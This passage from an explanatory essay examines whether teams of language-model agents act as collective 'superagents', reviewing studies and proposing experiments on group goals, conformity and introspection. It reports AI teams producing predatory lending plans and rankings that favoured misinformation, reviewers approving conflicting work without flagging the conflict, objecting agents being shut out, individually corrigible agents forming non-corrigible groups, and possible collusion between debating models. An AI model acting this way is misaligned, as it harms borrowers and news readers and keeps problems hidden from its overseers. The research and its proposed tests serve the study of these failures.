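Judging from the transcripts, review probably didn't help because reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve work that passed, without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In one run of the news task, a coder devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and sent it to the agent responsible for ranking articles. That agent had already written a more balanced method, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. A reviewer whose only job was to count false articles in the final list might do better. Shen and colleagues leave the study of agents that monitor the whole team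 to future work.

### Does alignment fail to compose?

A property *composes* if a group has it whenever all its members do. Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment "does not compose by default". The lending scenario is a good counterexample, and one is enough to show that a property doesn't always compose.

The researchers formally claim only that there are realistic scenarios in which a single agent follows its developer's specification and an organisation running the same model does not. The words "by default" suggest something stronger, that groups of aligned models will usually be less aligned than their members. The study can't establish this because the researchers looked for scenarios in which profit conflicts with ethics, and designed the software tasks so that no solution could fully satisfy both aims. An AI consultancy that had to shorten a hospital's waiting list might behave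 just as well as a single agent. The researchers say in their blog post that not all AI organisations are less ethical than single agents.

It is also unclear whether the members were aligned in their roles. The single-agent runs show that Opus 4.1 usually behaves well when it has the whole task, but a cost specialist answering requests from colleagues is in a different situation. If it calculates the income from late fees because a colleague asked, it may be following its specification perfectly, since nothing in the question is suspicious. We could say that every member was aligned but the group was not, or that the model's alignment didn't extend to these roles. Either way, testing single agents on the whole task would have missed the problem.

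Alignment can fail to carry over in other ways. The agents that De Marzo and colleagues studied changed their own opinions to match the majority, whereas the objectors in the consultancy lost their influence. De Marzo and colleagues argue that dealing with such effects will require sociology and institutional design as well as computer science. Anderson cites Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who found that agents that are individually *corrigible*, or willing to accept correction, can form a group that is not.

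### Lost information or a goal of its own?

A journalist who wrote that the consultancy put profit before borrowers and shut out its critics would be taking the intentional stance towards the whole firm. But the firm could have produced the same proposal without wanting anything, if warnings got lost between its members.

The clearest evidence of lost information comes from one run of the news task. False articles made up 20 per cent of a single agent's recommendations and 88 per cent of a team's. The team's list also attracted more views, 4.1 million compared with 2.7 million. In the team's documentation, one coder had written that the system should minimise the spread of misinformation. Another coder had ranked the articles by this formula:

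priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

Articles that looked more false therefore ranked higher. The formula doesn't include views, which a team that wanted views would surely have tried to estimate. The list was popular only because the researchers had made false articles popular, so someone who saw only the results might think the team was chasing views. The formula would make sense in a tool for moderators, who need to see the most suspicious articles first, so the coder may have misunderstood what the ranking was for.

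*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report, distinguishes *miscoordination*, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, from *emergent agency*, which includes group-level goals like the termite colony's. Miscoordination fits the news team well. Under emergent agency, the report warns of dangerous goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual". It calls for theories of how such goals arise and for ways to monitor collective agents and intervene on them.

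The lending scenario doesn't clearly involve an emergent goal in this sense. The goal of higher profits came from the client, the bank. The consultancy kept that goal but lost a limit on how to pursue it. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* uses simulations to argue that groups of agents in businesses "launder uncertainty", which would be another kind of loss. For instance, an analyst's rough guess might reach the board as a firm forecast.

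Anderson suggests that groups could end up with more ambitious goals than most individual agents have, because agents with ambitious goals need more help and so have more reason to recruit others to pursue them. Anderson describes the evidence so far as mixed. A goal that spreads this way starts with one member, so it would be the group's own only if it came to guide the group independently of that member.

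Researchers could test the information-loss explanation by giving every member of the consultancy the bank's full request and a clear statement of the ethical limits. If the gap closed, missing information would be the likely cause. If it remained, there must be another cause, though that could still be the members' helpfulness rather than a goal of the firm.

Researchers could also test whether the firm is protecting a goal by watching how its members treat colleagues who object. If members exclude anyone who slows them down, they should also exclude a colleague who keeps asking for neater spreadsheets. If they excluded only colleagues who threatened profits, and found new ways to do so when the researchers restored those colleagues' access, the firm would look more like it was protecting a goal. The client would also have to ask for something other than profit, such as the fairest possible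 loans, because a request for profit would itself explain why the members favoured profitable plans.

Even then, the goal might belong to the individual members. Anderson points out that interaction could make each agent less aligned, or that the group could be a less aligned agent than its members, and that these explanations overlap. To separate them, researchers could stop the consultancy halfway and ask each member, with its memory intact, to answer the bank's request alone. If most members now wrote the predatory plan, the interaction would have changed them individually. If they all refused, but produced the plan again once reconnected, the cause would be how the firm combined their work.

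## What can experiments on language models test about superagents in general?

A researcher could copy the agents in the AI consultancy halfway through a project, which nobody could do with a human firm's employees. Groups of language models therefore attract people with theories about superagents of every kind, including companies and ant colonies. But a result about language models may depend on something peculiar to them, and some of these peculiarities can make a collection of separate agents look like a superagent.

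### What an experimenter can control

*Beyond Static Responses* (2025) describes groups of language models as a "living laboratory" that researchers can rerun and manipulate in ways they can't with human teams. For instance, they can save a group's state, run the group from that point a hundred times and see how much the outcome varies by chance.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) used saved histories in this way. Its agents interacted for ten rounds. The researchers then wrote several versions of rounds 11 to 15, attached each version to every agent's real history, and followed it with neutral rounds. They measured how strongly the agents identified with their group right after the scripted events, and again 3 and 15 rounds later. Differences in identification between the versions can't come from the agents' characters or pasts, because these are the same in each. A psychologist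 would have to compare different groups of people, who might differ in other ways. The drawback is that the researchers, not the other agents, decide what happens in the scripted rounds.

*Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of these agents' knowledge is stored in plain text. In one system it reviews, six agents kept their identities, memories and routines in files that they constantly reread and could edit. An experimenter can delete a line from such a file and run the group again.

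Najarro and colleagues think language-model agents solve an old problem. Systems complex enough to do surprising things are usually too opaque to understand, while transparent systems, such as grids of simple cells, have very simple parts. A language-model agent is complex, but it communicates in words that researchers can read, and they can ask it why it did something.

### Asking the members

Najarro and colleagues warn that models' accounts of themselves can be deceptive or incomplete, and recommend checking these accounts against the models' behaviour, their internal activity and the traces that agents leave in shared files.

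A true answer may not be informative either. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the usual type of language model, only because its training taught it to say so. To find better evidence, the researchers inserted concepts into models' internal activity and checked whether the models' reports changed accordingly. The models reported their own states accurately only some of the time. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour have the same internal cause, and tries it on 32 pairs of specially trained models. A test like this requires access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

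Even an honest and self-aware member may know nothing about the group's goals. The agents in the naming game didn't know that a wider population existed, so none of them could have reported the population's preference for M. And *Silent Dissent* found that agents that give in to a majority can stop stating a premise they still represent internally.

Interviews are therefore more useful for suggesting explanations than for settling whether a group has a goal. Actions that require an agent to give something up are better evidence. In some conditions of *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, agents could spend 3 of their 10 points to switch teams, or 1 point to display their group's badge. If an agent professes loyalty but spends points to leave, its choice to leave is probably more informative than what it said.

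### How such experiments can mislead

The members of a group often share the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so they may agree without influencing one another. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) notes that models also change their answers when a prompt repeats a claim without attributing it to anyone, so a good control is to show an agent the same claim with no speaker. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) uses another control, comparing an agent that has read a colleague's message with one that has used the same amount of computation working alone. Researchers can also avoid shared weights by mixing models from different developers, although these models were probably trained on many of the same texts.

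Models have also read a great deal about human groups. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) warned in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents in the naming game might be repeating a known experiment. Similarly, a team of models told that it is a consultancy may act out the consultancies it has read about. We might still predict the team well by treating it as an agent, but its behaviour would be poor evidence that superagents form by themselves.

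Researchers can test for imitation by changing a familiar game so that the usual behaviour no longer works best. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both get nothing after a rejection. In the changed version, the responder got 40 points for rejecting, and so should have refused any offer below 40. Only one of twelve models set its minimum at 40. Two moved their minimum part of the way towards 40, and two moved it in the wrong direction. These were open models running on a single consumer graphics card, and the one that succeeded was the only one trained to reason, so today's best models may do much better.

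Prompts can supply the behaviour that researchers later describe as emergent. Riedl, for example, told some agents to think about the roles that others might be playing. Researchers can control for this by removing such hints one at a time. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) assigned no roles, and its agents still developed distinct ways of behaving. They also sometimes responded when another agent crashed, but never when their prompts left out the group context or didn't mention other agents.

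Results also change with the model and with details that shouldn't matter. Bin Tareaf found that listing two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Another model stopped forming conventions when its character description was written as a table instead of a sentence. Overall, changing what agents were told or how they were set up affected behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, while changing only the presentation did so in 8 of 71.

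*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) recommends checking whether a group's behaviour survives reasonable changes to prompts, memory and rules of interaction. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) suggests matching these checks to the type of claim. An exploratory finding needs repeats with different prompts, random seeds and models, while a claim about a mechanism also needs tests of plausible alternative set-ups. Most interesting claims about superagents are about mechanisms, so they need both.

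Finally, the designer often sets the group's goal, such as higher profits for the consultancy's client. Leaving the suspected goal out of every prompt helps, but a designer can also build a goal into how the members divide their work.

With these controls, one group of language models can refute a universal claim, such as that a group never prefers something its members disfavour. It can also show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it occurs in companies or ant colonies. After 9,115 runs, Bin Tareaf considered the formation of conventions robust but found no result strong enough to transfer to people. A general theory of superagents needs the same prediction to succeed in several kinds of group.

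### Would the group act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a definition that suits experiments, in which an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

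Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it heads right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that the ice gets worse and the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. The two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the ice will head left.

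A further experiment can show what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

The system has to be able to learn about the change. An ordinary thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for most systems that learn by trial and error, where the training process is an agent but the finished program usually isn't. A language model's weights are also fixed after training, but the model can respond to new information in its prompt, so a group of language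 models could meet the definition without retraining.

The number of agents in a system depends on how much detail we include when describing it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system made of a *critic* and an *actor*. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor's only goal is to take the action that the critic rates highest. Neither is trying to get the reward, but the system as a whole does what brings the most reward. A detailed description contains two agents, while a simpler description that includes only actions, their effects and rewards contains a single agent whose goal is reward. Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that the simpler description is a faithful summary of the detailed one.

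The method can mistake members that share a goal for a single agent. For example, when a robot helps a person and both want the same outcome, the method wrongly merges them. An experimenter who gives every member of a team the same goal could therefore find a "superagent" only because the members share that goal.

In *discovering agents*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper, Roman Leventov objected that the method can't really discover agents from data, because it requires researchers to change the hidden mechanisms that connect actions to their effects, which they often can't do outside a simulation. One of the paper's authors replied that its main value was to clarify concepts, and that the experiments only needed to be possible in principle. The objection is much weaker for language models in a simulated world, where the researcher sets the effects of every action.

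### A newsroom where nobody wants views

A researcher could apply the test to a pair of language-model agents that recommend news articles. The *forecaster* is told to predict, as accurately as possible, how many extra readers each article would gain from a recommendation. The *editor* is told to recommend the fifty articles with the highest numbers, but not what the numbers mean. Neither prompt mentions attracting readers as a goal, and the forecaster would be equally successful by correctly predicting that nobody would read anything.

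Each day, the forecaster sees how many extra readers recommendations brought to a sample of true and false articles. At first, readers prefer false articles. Once the two agents' choices have settled, the researcher saves the pair's state and continues from it in several versions of the world, keeping both agents' instructions the same. The table shows what the pair would recommend under each of three explanations of its behaviour.

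| Change to the world | The pair seeks views | The pair follows a fixed rule that favours false articles | The members avoid misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | False articles | False articles | True articles |
| Readers now prefer true articles | True articles | False articles | True articles |
| Recommendations bring no extra readers | No reason to favour either | False articles | True articles |
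| The articles have new reference numbers | False articles | False articles | True articles |

The fixed rule resembles the formula one coder wrote for the news team in the previous section. It would attract many readers in the original world, but only by accident, like the rock in the pipe. The last row is a control. If new reference numbers change the recommendations as much as new readers do, the pair is simply sensitive to its input.

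The researcher should repeat each version many times and with other models. Giving each agent the news about readers separately would also help. The forecaster would presumably change its numbers, but it can't recommend anything, and the editor has no reason to act on the news.

If the recommendations follow readership, the pair behaves like an agent whose goal is to get views, although neither member has that goal. But the designer in effect chose the goal by connecting a forecaster of readership to an editor that follows its forecasts. A more ambitious experiment would let a larger team divide its own work, then test whether the team has goals that came from neither the prompts nor the designer's arrangement.

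This design is a proposal. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their own version of the approach to groups of language models, but haven't done so. They think it could be used to study safety methods in which two models argue opposite sides of a question, since these could fail if the models colluded and acted as one agent. They also proved a result that could rule out some candidate superagents early. Roughly, if no member would change how it makes decisions, whatever happened elsewhere, the group wouldn't either.

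### Replacing the members

Companies often keep their aims after all their founders have left. To test whether a group of language models can do the same, it isn't enough to replace each member with a fresh copy that has the same prompt, because the copies might develop the same aim again on their own.

A better experiment would start with two teams that have identical prompts but have come to pursue different things because of their different histories. For example, one newsroom might favour local stories and the other foreign ones. The researcher would replace the members of both teams, one at a time, with identical new agents. If the teams still differed after all the original members had gone, the difference would have to come from what those members had left behind, such as files, messages and habits passed on to newcomers. Deleting the shared files would help to show which of these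 mattered. The researcher would also have to block each team's usual route to its stories to see whether it looked for another, because a habit can survive a change of staff without being a goal.

Nobody seems to have run this full design with language models. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* studied the loss of a member by including a model that kept crashing. In its baseline condition, the other agents responded to the crashes 13 times, in 6 of 21 runs. They only noted the absence in eight of these responses, took over the missing agent's task in two, and redistributed its work in three. This is some evidence that groups can repair themselves, but these groups usually didn't, and agents can carry on with an assigned task without having a group-level goal.

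Another system, TerraLingua, might suit the full experiment better. According to Najarro and colleagues, its agents have limited lifespans, so knowledge lasts only if agents pass it on or leave it in their shared world.

### Does the whole reshape its members?

Kulveit wants a theory in which the whole also influences its parts. A simple way to test for this influence would be to copy an agent, put one copy in a group and give the other the same amount of work alone. Both copies would then face the same decisions in private. If their choices differed, the researcher could delete the first copy's memories of the group and test it again. The difference should disappear, because ordinary conversation doesn't change a model's weights. The groups that He and colleagues trained on their own messages are an exception, because that training did change the weights. The effects of years at a company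 are also harder to remove from a human employee.

This would show that the agent's colleagues had influenced it, but not that the group as a whole had. To distinguish the two, the researcher could keep the colleagues' messages the same and change only something that belongs to the whole group, such as its written rules. Najarro and colleagues suggest looking for group influence in shared agreements and hierarchies, but leave open whether it occurs.

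Researchers have run parts of this design. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) put two agents with special instructions, meant to encourage attention to individuals, into groups of ten. On a measure of how much agents talked about group harmony, the two scored 83.2 per cent and their groups 84.5 per cent, compared with 78.2 per cent for groups without such agents. The paper concludes that the group transformed the newcomers rather than the reverse. These figures alone are weak support for that, because the two agents might have talked about harmony in any group. Testing the conclusion would require putting the same agents into a group with different habits. Adding neutral rounds, as in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, could show whether an effect lasts.

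### One agent or many?

To test the intentional stance directly, researchers would fit two models to part of a group's behaviour, one that treats the group as a single agent and one that models each member. They would then compare how well each predicts the rest of the group's behaviour, including what it does under new conditions.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a way to build the one-agent model without assuming that the group is competent. For any proposed goal, it considers imaginary agents that achieve the goal to different degrees and otherwise act as randomly as possible. The goal is a good explanation if one of these agents, even one that achieves the goal poorly, predicts the group's real behaviour well.

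The comparison also has to take account of complexity, since a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost anything. One standard method adds the length of the model to the length of the corrections it needs:

total = (*k*/2) log₂ *N* + *N* × *e*

*k* is how many adjustable numbers the model has, *N* is the number of decisions observed, and *e* is the average uncertainty, in bits, that the model leaves about each decision. A lower total is better.

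Suppose a group has ten members. The one-agent model has 3 adjustable numbers and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per decision, while the member-by-member model has 50 and leaves 0.4 bits.

| Decisions observed | One agent | Member by member |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 515 bits | 649 bits |
| 10,000 | 5,020 bits | 4,332 bits |

The one-agent model scores better than the alternative on records shorter than about 2,700 decisions and worse on longer ones. The group is the same in both cases, but with enough data, a small advantage in accuracy outweighs any fixed difference in the models' lengths. Researchers should therefore report accuracy and complexity separately, and decide before the experiment how much extra complexity a better prediction is worth.

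They also have to decide what counts as part of the description. An observer who already has a copy of the language model can describe each member by its prompt and files, which may be short. An observer without a copy would need billions of numbers to fully describe even one member.

This comparison is also still a proposal for groups of language models, and Jørgensen and colleagues' voting simulation didn't include a member-by-member model.

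### What the theories predict

Ikegami's *Collective Intelligence in LLM Agents* defines collective agency as a shift in where the information that predicts a system's behaviour is found, from individuals to the collective. Ikegami looked for such shifts in single-celled organisms and in the internal modules of a humanoid robot. Like synergy, such a shift could show that a system is integrated without showing that it has a goal.

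In Lee and colleagues' theory, listed in the table, agents combine their preferences in a logarithmic pool, so a group of identical agents has the same preferences as its members. But in the naming game, some populations of identical agents settled on a word their members had disfavoured. The theory's formula describes a single moment, so this result limits where it applies but doesn't refute it.

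| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Goals ascribed to the whole help to predict its behaviour in new conditions | A member-by-member model is no more complex and predicts better | In simulated voting, but without a member-by-member rival |
| Causal criterion (Kenton and colleagues) | A group agent changes its actions when it learns that they have different effects | A group that seems to have a goal ignores such changes | Proved for the actor and critic, and only proposed for language models |
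| Group judgments (List and Pettit) | A consistent group will sometimes reject what most of its members accept | Nothing could refute the theorem, but real groups might rarely face the dilemma | Not with language models |
| Hierarchical agency (Kulveit) | The whole shapes its members as well as being shaped by them | Changing the group's rules has no effect on members beyond that of their colleagues' messages | Only in part |
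| Logarithmic pooling (Lee and colleagues) | Members' shared favourites become more likely, and one member can rule an option out | The group prefers what identical members disfavour | Not directly, but naming-game reversals conflict with it for repeated interaction |
| Active inference (Waade and colleagues) | A single-agent model with preferences fits the group's choices | A model without group preferences predicts new choices equally well | In simulations, without such a rival |
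| Synergy (Riedl) | Members' behaviour jointly predicts the group's future better than separate records do | Agents that never interact score equally high | In a guessing game, with mixed results |
| Shift of predictive information (Ikegami) | Individuals' own histories become less predictive as a collective agent forms | The same shift occurs in systems with no goals | In cells and a robot's modules |
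| General collective intelligence (Woolley and colleagues) | Groups that do well on one task tend to do well on others | Members' own abilities explain the whole pattern | In people, with disputed results |
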